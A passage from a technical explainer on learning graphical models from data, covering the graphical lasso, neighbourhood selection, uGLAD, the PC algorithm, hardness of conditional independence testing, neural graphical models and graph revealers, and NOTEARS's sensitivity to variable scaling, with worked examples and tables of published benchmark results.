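Under this rule, whether the graph in the collider example has an edge between A and B depends on ρ. Suppose the three variables are standardised to variance 1 and the data are unlimited. A and C correlate at 0.577, as do B and C, while A and B have zero correlation. With edges only from A to C and from B to C, the correlation between A and B in the fitted model is (0.577 − ρ)². At ρ = 0.1 this is 0.23, which is more than 0.1 from the true value of zero, so the edge between A and B appears. At ρ = 0.2 it is 0.14, which is within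 0.2 of zero, so the edge is absent. The edge disappears at about ρ = 0.17.

The edge between A and B is not weak, since their partial correlation is −0.5. But with a penalty of ρ = 0.2, the graphical lasso omits this edge however many rows the data has, and returns the skeleton of the Bayesian network instead of the conditional-independence graph. An analyst who moralised the Bayesian network to make it comparable with this output would add the A–B edge and so create a disagreement.

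The data alone do not determine the penalty ρ. Friedman and colleagues applied the method to measurements of 11 proteins in 7,466 cells and drew the graph for 12 values of ρ. One of these graphs shared about half the edges and half the non-edges of a published Bayesian network for the same data. The researchers also tried cross-validation, which fits the model to nine tenths of the rows and checks it on the remaining tenth. The model did best in this check with no penalty, which would join all 55 pairs of proteins.

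Small changes in ρ can greatly change the estimate's error. In *GLAD*, Shrivastava, Chen and colleagues (2019) simulated data from known precision matrices and measured the squared error of the estimate as a share of the true matrix's squared size. With one common solver, the error was 62% at ρ = 0.01, 11% at ρ = 0.03 and 36% at ρ = 0.2. Researchers working with real data don't know the true matrix, so they can't use this error to choose ρ.

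### One regression per variable

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's method, neighbourhood selection, uses the regressions instead. It predicts each variable from all the others with the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty λ on the absolute size of the coefficients. The variables with non-zero coefficients are the predicted variable's estimated neighbours.

Each pair of variables appears in two regressions, which may disagree in a finite sample. For example, B may have a non-zero coefficient in the regression for A while A has a zero coefficient in the regression for B. The "or" rule adds an edge if either coefficient is non-zero, while the "and" rule requires both to be non-zero and so gives a graph with fewer edges.

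Friedman and colleagues show that the graphical lasso solves almost the same regressions as neighbourhood selection, but replaces the sample covariances of the predictors with its own shrunken estimates. This difference can change whether an edge is included. When the penalties are scaled so that both methods give the same result for two variables, neighbourhood selection keeps the edge between A and B in the collider example until the penalty reaches about 0.21. At a penalty of 0.19, it returns three edges and the graphical lasso returns two.

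Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the penalty λ that predicts best, which cross-validation aims to find, can give the wrong graph. In their example, all the variables are independent except for one correlated pair. As the numbers of rows and variables grow, the probability of a wrong neighbourhood for a variable in that pair approaches 1, because the lasso also selects irrelevant variables. The lasso shrinks real coefficients along with false ones, so good prediction needs a light penalty, which fails to remove all the false ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead set λ high enough that the estimated graph is unlikely to join two unconnected parts of the true graph.

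Even with a good penalty, the method requires that the true graph be sparse and that the partial correlations on its edges not be too small. It also requires neighbourhood stability, which rules out non-neighbours that can stand in for a variable's whole neighbourhood. Suppose A depends on two independent variables, U and V, with equal positive coefficients, and B = 0.6U + 0.6V + noise. B is not a neighbour of A, because it adds nothing to the prediction of A once U and V are known. But apart from the noise, a coefficient of 1 on B contributes the same to the prediction as coefficients of 0.6 on both U and V. The penalty is 1 for using B and 1.2 for using U and V, so the lasso includes B in the prediction of A and creates a false edge.

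Zhou, Rütimann and colleagues (2010), in *High-dimensional Covariance Estimation Based On Gaussian Graphical Models*, relax this condition by adding a second step. They run the regressions, delete the small coefficients, and then refit the precision matrix without a penalty, allowing non-zero entries only where an edge remains. They found that this usually estimated the matrix better than the graphical lasso, and never clearly worse. The user must also choose a second number, the size below which coefficients are deleted.

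### uGLAD: a solver turned into a neural network

A single penalty for every pair may be too heavy for some and too light for others, but choosing hundreds of penalties by hand is impractical. Shrivastava, Chajewska and colleagues (2022), in *uGLAD*, train a neural network to set them. The network copies the steps of an ordinary graphical lasso solver that works with two versions of the precision matrix. One version, Θ, fits the data, and the other, Z, is sparse. A second penalty, λ, controls how close the two must stay. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in neighbourhood selection.) The procedure runs as follows:

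1. Calculate the sample covariance matrix S. Add a constant to its diagonal, so that an inverse exists even with few rows, and use that inverse as the first Θ.
2. Update Θ with a formula that balances fit to S against closeness to Z. The formula always gives a valid precision matrix.
3. Update Z by taking the new Θ and moving every off-diagonal entry towards zero by a threshold. Entries smaller than the threshold become exactly zero.
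4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, such as 30.
5. Calculate the loss, −log det Θ + tr(SΘ), which measures how badly the result fits the data. Adjust the network to lower it, and start again from step 1.
6. After a set number of rounds, convert the final Θ to partial correlations, which give the edges and their signs.

In an ordinary solver, the threshold in step 3 is the same for every entry. In uGLAD, a small neural network calculates a separate threshold for each entry from that entry's current values in Θ, S and Z. Another small network sets λ. Unrolling treats the 30 repetitions as layers of one large network, which makes it possible to calculate how each weight affects the final loss. The layers share the same weights, so the model has very few of them.

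uGLAD's design comes from an earlier model, GLAD, which Shrivastava and colleagues trained on simulated datasets with known precision matrices. The loss was the distance between the estimated and true matrices. Using GLAD on real data therefore meant assuming that the real graph resembled the simulated ones. uGLAD needs no known graphs, because its loss uses only the covariance matrix of the dataset being analyzed.

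That loss contains no penalty for edges. Alone, it is lowest at the inverse of the sample covariance matrix, whose graph connects every pair of variables. Any sparsity in the output must come from the thresholds in step 3 and from stopping the training before the network has learned to make those thresholds negligible. Users of uGLAD no longer choose ρ, but they choose the number of layers, the learning rate and the number of training rounds, which can also affect the edges.

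Shrivastava and colleagues compared uGLAD with a standard graphical lasso program whose penalty was set by cross-validation. They measured accuracy as the probability that a true edge ranks above a pair of variables with no edge between them. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Simulated data | Rows | Graphical lasso | uGLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 25 variables | 10 | 0.505 | 0.572 |
| Gaussian, 25 variables | 50 | 0.617 | 0.651 |
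| Gene activity, 100 genes | 20 | 0.670 | 0.774 |
| Gene activity, 100 genes | 1,000 | 0.839 | 0.909 |

uGLAD did better in every row, although with 50 rows of Gaussian data the gap is small compared with the variation between test graphs. These figures measure how well each method ranks the pairs. They leave open where to draw the line between edges and non-edges, which is where methods often disagree.

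GLAD did less well in an outside test. In *Learning Graph Structure from Convolutional Mixtures* (2022), a study of a related graph-recovery task, GLAD with 30 layers returned a graph with no edges for one family of random graphs. With 50 layers and retuning, its error was only 1% lower than that of the empty graph.

uGLAD also keeps the Gaussian assumption, despite being a neural network. Its only input is the covariance matrix, so two tables with the same covariances give the same graph, whatever curves or steps they contain. The same is true of the graphical lasso and neighbourhood selection. All three can therefore join the two conditionally independent variables in Kugler and colleagues' example with jumps. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the graphical lasso objective is also justified for non-Gaussian data. That justification concerns how well it estimates the precision matrix,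 and does not make a zero in that matrix equivalent to conditional independence. For a table with categorical columns, the user must first decide what to put in place of a covariance.

### Independence tests and the PC algorithm

Significance tests can also produce a CI graph directly. For each pair of variables, a program tests the hypothesis that the two are independent given all the others, and draws an edge if the test rejects it.

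The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses such tests to learn a directed graph instead. Shrivastava and Chajewska list it among the first methods for learning Bayesian networks. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes the edge between any two that test as independent. It then tests each remaining pair given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. As soon as a pair tests as independent given some set of variables, the algorithm removes the edge and records the set.

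The algorithm uses the recorded separating sets to direct edges. Suppose A and B have no edge between them, but each has an edge to C. If C was not in the set that separated A from B, then C must be a collider, and the algorithm directs both edges into C. If one direction of a remaining edge would create a cycle or a new collider, the algorithm directs that edge the other way. The resulting graph represents a Markov equivalence class, with some edges left undirected.

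In the collider example, the PC algorithm removes the edge between A and B in its first round, because the two are independent without conditioning on any other variable. It ends with A → C ← B. A program that tests each pair given all the other variables keeps all three edges, even if it uses the same test at the same significance level.

An incorrect test result can do more damage in the PC algorithm because later steps depend on earlier ones. If a test fails to detect a weak dependence, the algorithm permanently removes an edge, which changes the conditioning sets it tries next and the colliders it finds.

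For continuous data, the usual test is whether the partial correlation is zero. Its threshold is calculated for Gaussian data, as Bounliphone and Blaschko (2016) explain in *A U-statistic Approach to Hypothesis Testing for Structure Discovery*. In their simulations with other distributions, tests of this kind produced more false edges than their significance level allowed. Their proposed threshold is valid for a much wider range of distributions, but it is conservative, so the test misses more real edges, and it requires more rows than variables.

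Coarse measurement causes a similar problem. *A Sample Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025) deals with continuous quantities recorded only as categories, such as income in bands. Incomes vary within a band, so conditioning on the band does not remove all of income's influence. In simulations, the chi-square and partial correlation tests gave too many false positives on such data, while a new test designed to recover relationships between the underlying quantities kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

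### Four rules for one correlation

With only two variables in the table, there is nothing to condition on, so an edge means the same in a Bayesian network as in a CI graph. If both variables are also Gaussian and standardised, the methods make the same assumptions about the data. Any remaining disagreement comes from the rule each method uses to decide whether to include an edge.

Let r be the sample correlation and N the number of rows. Adding an edge raises the log-likelihood by −(N/2) log(1 − r²) and adds one parameter. AIC requires a gain of more than 1, and BIC a gain of more than (log N)/2. A 5% test requires r to be further from zero than it would be in 95% of samples from independent variables. The graphical lasso requires the absolute value of r to exceed ρ, here set to 0.1. The smallest correlations that produce an edge are:

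| Rule | 100 rows | 1,000 rows | 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| 5% test | 0.197 | 0.062 | 0.006 |
| BIC | 0.212 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| Graphical lasso, ρ = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

In the same 1,000 rows, a correlation of 0.07 counts as an edge under AIC and the 5% test but not under BIC or the graphical lasso. Adding the edge raises the log-likelihood by 2.5, which is above AIC's threshold of 1 but below BIC's threshold of 3.5.

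Each rule amounts to a test at its own significance level. Among 1,000 pairs of unrelated variables, each with 1,000 rows, AIC would join about 157 pairs, the 5% test would join 50, BIC 9, and the graphical lasso 1 or 2. The stricter rules join fewer unrelated pairs but miss more weak dependences.

How the four rules rank in strictness also depends on the number of rows. With a penalty of ρ = 0.1, the graphical lasso is the most lenient of the four at 100 rows and by far the strictest at 100,000. In theory, ρ should shrink as rows are added, roughly in proportion to √(log d / N), where d is the number of variables and N the number of rows. An analyst who uses the same ρ for a small pilot study and a large follow-up is in effect applying a stricter rule to the follow-up.

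### Why every test needs an assumption

In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that no useful test of conditional independence works for all continuous data without assumptions such as Gaussian variables or linear relationships. Suppose X, Y and Z are continuous, and a test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. Then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are dependent given Z, however many rows there are, so it is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

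This is because a continuous Z can contain information that a test misses. Suppose X and Y are dependent given Z, and a test detects this. Suppose each value of Z is then replaced with a number that matches it to ten decimal places but whose later digits encode X. The new Z determines X, so Y gives no further information about X, and the two are conditionally independent given Z. A test that uses only ten decimal places receives the same data as before, so it still rejects conditional independence, now wrongly. Shah and Peters's proof also covers tests that use every digit.

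Tests of ordinary independence avoid this problem. Shuffling the Y column destroys any link with X, so comparing the real table with shuffled copies keeps the false-positive rate at 5% for any distribution. When the test must also account for a third variable, Z, shuffling Y destroys its link with Z too. Shuffling only among rows with the same Z would preserve that link, but if Z is continuous, no two rows share a value. A conditional test can therefore fail to account for a subtle effect of Z and report a false dependence, as *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) explains.

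If Z is categorical, rows do share values and the theorem does not apply, but the practical difficulty remains. In a table of 20 yes-or-no variables, testing one pair given all the others means dividing the rows among 262,144 combinations of values, most of which will be empty.

For continuous data, a test can control false positives and still detect dependence only if it rules out some distributions in advance. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the main ways to do this. One is to assume a parametric model, such as the Gaussian model commonly used with the PC algorithm. Another is to assume that the distribution of X given Z is known, perhaps from a very large separate dataset. The test can then draw artificial values of X for each row from that distribution and compare them with the real ones. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025)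 notes that this controls false positives at any chosen level only if the assumed distribution is right.

A third option is to assume that the distributions of X and Y change smoothly with Z. Rows with similar values of Z are then almost interchangeable, so a local permutation test sorts the rows into bins by Z and shuffles the values of X within each bin. Wide bins leave some influence of Z in place and cause false positives, while narrow bins contain too few rows to detect much.

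Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumption is easier to judge. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, then checks whether the residuals have zero covariance. The test mainly requires the regressions to be accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/N. In Kugler and colleagues' example with jumps, a straight line fails this requirement and a regression that can follow jumps meets it, so the choice of regression determines whether the false edge appears. The test can also miss some kinds of dependence. For example, if X is standard normal, Y = X², and Z is unrelated to both, then Y depends completely on X but their covariance is zero.

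The theorem covers only tests that control false positives for all distributions at once. Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee. For each distribution, their false positive rate falls to 5% as rows are added, but no number of rows is enough for every distribution. The t-test for a mean has only this weaker guarantee and works well, so it seemed possible that a conditional independence test could do the same. Two published papers had presented general tests of this kind, but both proofs contained errors.

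*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) closed most of this gap. For any test with the weaker guarantee, some dependent distributions remain almost undetectable because the rejection rate ends up barely above 5%, however many rows there are. This is true even if the dependent distributions must have smooth densities.

The weaker guarantee allows a kind of test that Shah and Peters's theorem rules out. Sutherland constructed one that needs no smoothness assumptions and, with enough rows, rejects more than 5% of the time for every dependent distribution. The user sets a threshold for the strength of dependence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Above the threshold, the rejection rate approaches 100%, and at half the threshold it approaches 52.5%. Lowering the threshold towards zero as rows are added would eventually detect every dependence, but would also bring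 back uncontrolled false positives for some distributions. The number of rows needed can't be known in advance, because it depends on the unknown distribution.

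## How do neural graphical models obtain a graph?

The user supplies the graph for a neural graphical model (NGM), and the model learns only how each variable depends on its neighbours in that graph. A related model, the neural graph revealer (NGR), learns the edges and the dependences together. The two models have the same inventors and almost the same neural network, so readers can easily assume that an NGM learned edges that came from another method.

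Both models can fit curved and stepped relationships, which methods that work only from covariances can miss or misread.

### One network for the whole table

*Neural Graphical Models* (Shrivastava and Chajewska, 2022) uses a single network with one input and one output for each variable. The network takes in a row of the table, and its outputs should reproduce that row. One or more layers of hidden units connect the inputs to the outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

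Such a network could reproduce every row perfectly by copying each input to its own output. To learn anything about dependence, it has to predict each variable from other variables. The path matrix makes it possible to impose this. For weight matrices W₁ to W_L, it is:

P = |W₁| × |W₂| × … × |W_L|

The bars mean the absolute value of every entry. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the product of the absolute weights along each route through the network from input i to output j, summed over all such routes. If Pᵢⱼ is zero, every route contains a zero weight, so output j cannot depend on input i.

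An NGM minimises:

Σ ‖x − f(x)‖² + λ log ‖P ∗ Sᶜ‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between each row x and the network's output f(x), summed over all rows. In the second term, Sᶜ has a 1 for each pair that the supplied graph leaves unjoined and a 0 for every other pair. The symbol ∗ multiplies matching entries, and ‖·‖₁ adds up their absolute values, so this term measures the total size of the forbidden paths, including those from a variable to itself.

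The supplied graph may come from an expert or another learning method. If it is a Bayesian network, the NGM predicts each variable from its Markov blanket, so the arrowheads have no effect. Given A → C ← B, the NGM predicts A from both B and C, as it would if the user had supplied a triangle connecting all three variables.

*Federated Learning with Neural Graphical Models* (Chajewska and Shrivastava, 2023) describes a scheme for organisations that cannot pool their data, in which the graph is built before any NGM is trained. Each organisation learns a graph from its own table, with uGLAD or any other method, and a central server combines the graphs by keeping every edge that appears in at least one of them. All the organisations then train NGMs on the combined graph, so a false edge from one small table enters every organisation's model. The NGM may fit a nearly flat function along that edge,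 but it does not remove the edge from the graph.

### Learning the edges as well

Shrivastava and Chajewska (2023), in *Neural Graph Revealers*, keep the network and replace the penalty. An NGR minimises:

Σ ‖x − f(x)‖² + λ ‖sym(P) ∗ I‖₁ + γ ‖sym(P)‖₁

Here sym(P) averages the path from i to j with the path from j to i, and I is the identity matrix, which picks out the paths from each variable to itself. The λ term discourages self-prediction, and the γ term discourages paths of every kind. After training, sym(P) is the learned graph. Because of the averaging, a path in either direction is enough for an edge, as under the "or" rule in neighbourhood selection. (The paper's algorithm listing prints both penalties with minus signs, which would reward paths. The plus signs in its main equation are the correct ones.)

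The NGR objective also resembles neighbourhood selection when all relationships are linear, because it is then close to a set of lasso regressions, one per variable, with a shared penalty. The NGR therefore estimates something like a CI graph. In the collider example C = A + B + noise, a light penalty gives all three edges, and increasing it removes the edge between A and B first.

The λ penalty must also be large enough to stop variables from predicting themselves. Suppose a variable has variance 1 and no relationship with any other, and the objective averages the squared error over the rows. Copying a fraction a of the input leaves an error of (1 − a)² and adds a penalty of (λ + γ)a. The total is smallest when a = 1 − (λ + γ)/2, so the copying stops only when λ + γ reaches 2. Below that, each variable partly predicts itself and depends less on its neighbours, so real edges can disappear.

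### Training and its sensitivities

Training an NGM has three steps:

1. Fit the network to the data with no penalty. At this stage it is free to copy inputs to outputs.
2. Set λ from the size of the forbidden paths in the fitted network.
3. Continue training with both terms, optionally recalculating λ after each pass through the data.

Shrivastava and Chajewska found that a fixed λ, chosen to bring the two terms to a similar size, works about as well, and they recommend values between 0.01 and 100. They start with twice as many hidden units as variables. In their experience, extra layers mainly reduce the prediction error, while wider layers help the network's dependencies match the graph. They suggest first fitting a network with every pair of variables connected, to find out how low the prediction error can go. They admit that tuning can be tedious and take a fair amount of experimentation.

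An NGR starts with every input connected to every output. According to Shrivastava and Chajewska, the prediction error usually falls first during training and levels off, then the penalty terms fall while the error rises slightly, and finally both decline together. Stopping early therefore leaves surplus paths in the graph. They advise a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and many passes through the data. They also report that the result can be sensitive to the learning rate, the optimiser and the width of the hidden layer, and that λ is "tricky to decide".

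They suggest choosing the penalties by prediction error on held-out rows. This calls for caution, because Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the lasso penalty that predicts best can select false neighbours. An NGR with linear relationships is so similar to the lasso that it should have the same problem.

Another option is to take the logarithm of the penalty terms. This is harmless in an NGM, because the forbidden paths should be zero anyway. In an NGR, however, the objective is then lowest for a network with no paths at all, which means an empty graph, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Training can return a useful graph only if it settles somewhere other than this minimum.

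### What a path score can show

The slope of a ReLU unit is always 0 or 1, so Pᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how steeply output j can change with input i. If Pᵢⱼ is zero, output j does not depend on input i in the fitted network, but if Pᵢⱼ is positive, output j may or may not depend on input i.

A path score can be large even when the output does not depend on the input. Suppose two hidden units both receive a variable x with weight 1, and the output adds the first unit and subtracts the second. The output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is zero for every x, but the path score is 1 × 1 + 1 × |−1| = 2.

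In an NGR, the γ penalty discourages pairs of cancelling paths, because they add to the penalty without improving the fit. A perfectly trained NGR would not contain them, though an imperfectly trained one might. An NGM has no penalty on the supplied edges, so its training doesn't discourage cancelling paths there. A positive path score along a supplied edge is therefore not evidence that the edge belongs in the graph.

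Categorical data create the same problem without any cancellation. *Learning of Discrete Graphical Models with Neural Networks* (Abhijith J., Lokhov and colleagues, 2020) points out that many different functions of a continuous input agree when the input takes only a few values. Suppose y is either −1 or 1 and the output is ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y). One term is always 1 and the other 0, so the output is always 1, but the path score is again 2.

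They studied this in their own method, which trains a separate network for each variable and reads the edges from the weights on its inputs. To remedy it, they set all those weights to zero before training and penalise their absolute size. With 400,000 rows from a random graph on 20 yes-or-no variables, the weights then fell into two clearly separate groups, and a cut-off between them recovered the graph perfectly. On a denser graph the groups overlapped, and the method misclassified a few pairs even with a million rows.

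Squared error also limits which dependences an NGR can find. The prediction that minimises it is the conditional mean, so an NGR can detect a dependence between two variables only if the average of one changes with the value of the other. If X is standard normal and Y = X², for example, their covariance is zero, but an NGR can find the edge because the average of Y changes with X. Suppose instead that Y is X with its sign flipped at random by a coin toss. X and Y always have the same absolute value, but the average of each is zero whatever the value of the other. The best prediction of either variable under squared error therefore doesn't use the other, and the γ penalty removes the edge.

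Gradient-based training usually leaves many small path scores instead of exact zeros, so researchers have to decide which scores count as edges. Shrivastava and Chajewska applied an NGR to birth records and used a threshold to keep only the strongest edges. Abhijith J. and colleagues look for a gap in the histogram of weights. They note that too light a penalty leaves no cluster near zero, while too heavy a penalty pushes every weight towards zero.

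### Two tests on ten-variable chains

Shrivastava and Chajewska tested both models on simulated Gaussian data from a chain of ten variables, in which edges join only consecutive variables. The true graph has 9 of the 45 possible edges.

The two tests look similar but measure different things. In the NGR test, the network had to find the chain from the data, whereas in the NGM test it received the true chain along with 2,000 rows of data. Shrivastava and Chajewska fitted the NGM, used it to generate artificial rows, and ran uGLAD on those rows to see whether it would recover the chain.

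| Test | Rows used to find the graph | Area under precision-recall curve | Chance that an edge outranks a non-edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGR on chain data | 100 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| NGR on chain data | 500 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| NGR on chain data | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| uGLAD on rows generated by an NGM | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| uGLAD on rows generated by an NGM | 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| uGLAD on rows generated by an NGM | 4,000 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

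Precision is the share of reported edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges that the method reports. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes both across all thresholds. A random ranking would score about 0.2 here, since a fifth of the pairs are edges, so the NGR was only modestly better than chance at 100 rows. At 1,000 rows, an edge outranked a non-edge nine times in ten, but a fair number of non-edges still ranked near the top because they are four times as common.

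The NGM was given a chain in advance, so its score measures how well the fitted model preserved that chain and how well uGLAD could recover it from the output. Comparing 0.63 with 0.84 at 1,000 rows therefore does not show that the NGM is better at finding graphs. The chain also guides how the model generates rows. The model draws one variable, then moves outward along the supplied edges, drawing each variable given those before it. The rows in the lower half of the table do not add evidence, because they are artificial and the NGM that generated them had been trained on the same 2,000 real rows each time.

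The fitted model did well in the NGM test. Its functions were straight lines with slopes in the expected directions. In the example that Shrivastava and Chajewska illustrate, uGLAD recovered all nine edges with the right signs but also added three false ones.

### The target graph affects the score

A chain is an easy target for any method because it has no colliders, and so no extra edges between parents to find. *Covariate-dependent Graphical Model Estimation via Neural Networks with Statistical Guarantees* (Lin, Zhang and Michailidis, 2025) includes tests with and without such edges.

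One method is for graphs that change with an outside variable, such as a brain network that changes with age. A neural network takes the outside variable as input and returns regression coefficients for predicting each variable in the table from the others. At any given age, the prediction is linear, but the coefficients can vary with age in any way. Two variables are connected by an edge if the coefficients between them are large.

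Lin and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 simulated rows. In four of their six settings, the target was the set of non-zero entries in a precision matrix. In the other two, the data came from a directed graph and the target was its moral graph. For comparison, they ran neighbourhood selection and the graphical lasso. They helped both methods by sorting the rows into groups that shared the same true graph and reporting the best score over a range of penalties. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve.

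| Simulated data | Neural estimator | Neighbourhood selection | Graphical lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, simple effect of outside variables | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Gaussian, complex effect | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Transformed Gaussian, simple effect | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Transformed Gaussian, complex effect | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Directed graph, linear relationships | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
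| Directed graph, curved relationships | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The neural estimator's score fell from at least 0.90 to 0.76 when the target was a moral graph, even though the relationships were linear. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the edges between parents of a common child, which tend to be weak. The settings also differ in other ways, including the graph's shape, so the target may not explain the whole drop.

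An example shows why those edges are weak. Let C = aA + bB + noise, where A, B and the noise are independent with variance 1. The partial correlation between the parents, A and B, is then minus the product of the partial correlations of A with C and B with C. With a = b = 1, each parent's partial correlation with C is 0.71, and the one between the parents is −0.5. With a = b = 0.3, these fall to 0.29 and −0.08. A partial correlation of size 0.29 reaches the 5% significance threshold at about 50 rows, and one of size 0.08 at about 560. With 200 rows, a test at that threshold would usually detect the two skeleton edges and miss the edge between A and B.

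That output matches the skeleton perfectly but misses an edge of the moral graph. The same list of edges can therefore receive different scores in two papers, and a published accuracy means little unless the reader knows which graph the researchers used as the truth.

### Learning arrows without a search

NGRs and Lin and colleagues' method both produce undirected graphs. Other researchers have used the same kind of gradient-based training to learn directed graphs, where the difficulty is ensuring that the graph has no cycles. Hill-climbing checks each change to the graph for cycles, while NOTEARS, introduced by Zheng and colleagues in 2018, expresses the no-cycles rule as an equation.

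Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, set out the idea. NOTEARS represents the graph on d variables by a matrix W, whose entries are the coefficients on the arrows, with zero for no arrow. It looks for the W that gives the best fit, with a penalty on large entries, subject to h(W) = 0, where:

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d

The product W ∘ W squares each entry of W, so none is negative. The matrix exponential is a weighted sum of powers of this matrix, and the diagonal of the kth power adds up all routes of k arrows that return to their starting point. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal. Subtracting d removes the zeroth power, which has no arrows. The result is a weighted total of all the cycles, and it is zero only if there are none.

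If two variables each have an arrow to the other with coefficient 1, then h, which measures cycles, is about 1.09. Reducing one coefficient to 0.1 lowers h to about 0.01, and removing that arrow lowers it to zero. Because h changes smoothly, a program can adjust all the coefficients at once while increasing the penalty on h until the cycles disappear.

A later version, NOTEARS-MLP, handles curved relationships with a separate neural network for each variable. Shrivastava and Chajewska note that this takes far more parameters than an NGR's single network. NOTEARS-MLP omits an arrow when the first-layer weights for that input are all zero. As with the path matrix, a non-zero weight does not prove that the input matters.

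### How a change of units can reverse an arrow

When there are only two variables, independence relations cannot determine the direction of the arrow between them, but linear NOTEARS still returns a direction based on their variances.

Suppose A has variance 1 and B = A + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. We measure each graph by its total squared error per row. A variable without parents contributes its full variance, and a variable with a parent contributes the variance its parent doesn't explain.

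| Units | Error for A → B | Error for B → A | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B |
| Both variables standardised | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | tie |
| A in units a tenth of the size | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | B → A |

The first result is correct, and Loh and Bühlmann's theorem about equal noise variances explains why. The last row describes the same two quantities, but with A measured in, say, millimetres instead of centimetres, and the arrow points the other way.

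Rescaling can also change which variables the program connects. In the collider example, the true graph A → C ← B has the lowest error in the original units, at 3. Once all three variables are standardised, its error is 2.33, while a graph with the arrows A → C, A → B and C → B has an error of 2.17. The program will then add a false edge between A and B unless the penalty on extra arrows outweighs the difference.

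In simulated data, the variables' scales usually make the true graph easier to recover. Each variable inherits variance from its parents and adds its own noise, so variances tend to grow along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues drew attention to this pattern in 2021 and called it varsortability. According to Yi and colleagues, Reisach's group found that NOTEARS and a similar method, GOLEM, became much less accurate when the scales changed.

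Changing a variable's units does not affect the PC algorithm with partial correlations, because correlations do not depend on units. Nor does it change how the BIC for continuous data ranks graphs. That score allows each variable its own noise variance and uses the logarithm of that variance, so a change of units adds the same amount to every graph's score. But an NGR adds up squared errors, as NOTEARS does. If one column is in grams and the rest are in kilograms or years, its errors can dominate the total, and the choice of scale affects which edges remain after the penalty is applied.

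### Twelve methods under eight violated assumptions

Yi and colleagues tested how well 12 methods work when their assumptions fail, in more than 70,000 runs on over 2,400 simulated datasets. For the linear methods, they started with data that had straight-line relationships and equal noise variances. They then broke one assumption at a time. The table gives structural Hamming distances for ten-variable graphs, averaged over ten datasets of 2,000 rows each. This distance is the number of arrows you would have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph, so lower is better. GES is greedy equivalence search.

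| Data | PC | GES | NOTEARS | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 12.4 | 13.8 | 1.5 | 25.6 |
| Unmeasured common causes | 18.1 | 25.9 | 8.5 | 27.9 |
| Measurement error | 19.4 | 20.2 | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| Autoregressive effects | 14.5 | 20.8 | 12.2 | 27.9 |
| Two groups of rows with different noise | 13.8 | 15.5 | 5.5 | 26.3 |
| Effects that cancel (unfaithful) | 13.9 | 17.8 | 2.7 | 26.1 |
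| Values missing at random | 13.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 | 27.5 |
| Curved relationships | 17.1 | 16.2 | 19.0 | 28.3 |
| Standardised variables | 12.4 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 26.7 |

NOTEARS had the fewest errors of the three methods in every row except the last two. Cancelling effects barely worsened its results because it does not infer missing arrows from independences. Yi and colleagues conclude that differentiable methods such as NOTEARS are robust to the usual violations other than a change of scale.

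That exception casts doubt on some of the other rows. One of the 12 methods, Var-SortnRegress, relies on the order of the variances. Yi and colleagues also measured how often each graph would mispredict the effect of an intervention, using the structural intervention distance, for which lower is again better. When all assumptions held, Var-SortnRegress scored 8.4 and PC scored 40.9. Var-SortnRegress stayed between 8.6 and 16.5 under six of the violations, so the variances still indicated the direction of the arrows in those datasets. On standardised data, it scored 54.5 and NOTEARS scored 60.5, close to the 64.0 of a random graph, while PC stayed at 40.9.

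Neural methods for curved relationships gave more mixed results. When the variables were standardised, NOTEARS-MLP went from 12.4 errors to 16.1, but GraN-DAG improved from 12.7 to 10.0. The best method on these data was CAM, which models each variable as a sum of curves, one for each parent. It made 4.7 errors with or without standardising. Yi and colleagues suspected that the simulated curves suited CAM, so they generated new data from small neural networks. NOTEARS-MLP then did better under most violations, but on standardised data it still made 18.2 errors, compared with 12.4 for CAM.

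All these figures are better than a user should expect. Yi and colleagues gave each method its best settings for each dataset, which nobody can identify without knowing the true graph. They also treated any edge that PC or GES left undirected as having the right direction.

Yi and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Deng and colleagues, who showed that a different loss function can make linear methods of this kind independent of scale. With the ordinary squared error, the problem is hard to avoid in real tables. A column of weights in grams and a column of ages in years have no common unit, so they have no natural scale on which their noise variances could be equal. A quick check is to rerun the program after changing the units of a few columns, since any arrow that reverses owed its direction to the units.

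## What happens when the data mix categories and measurements?

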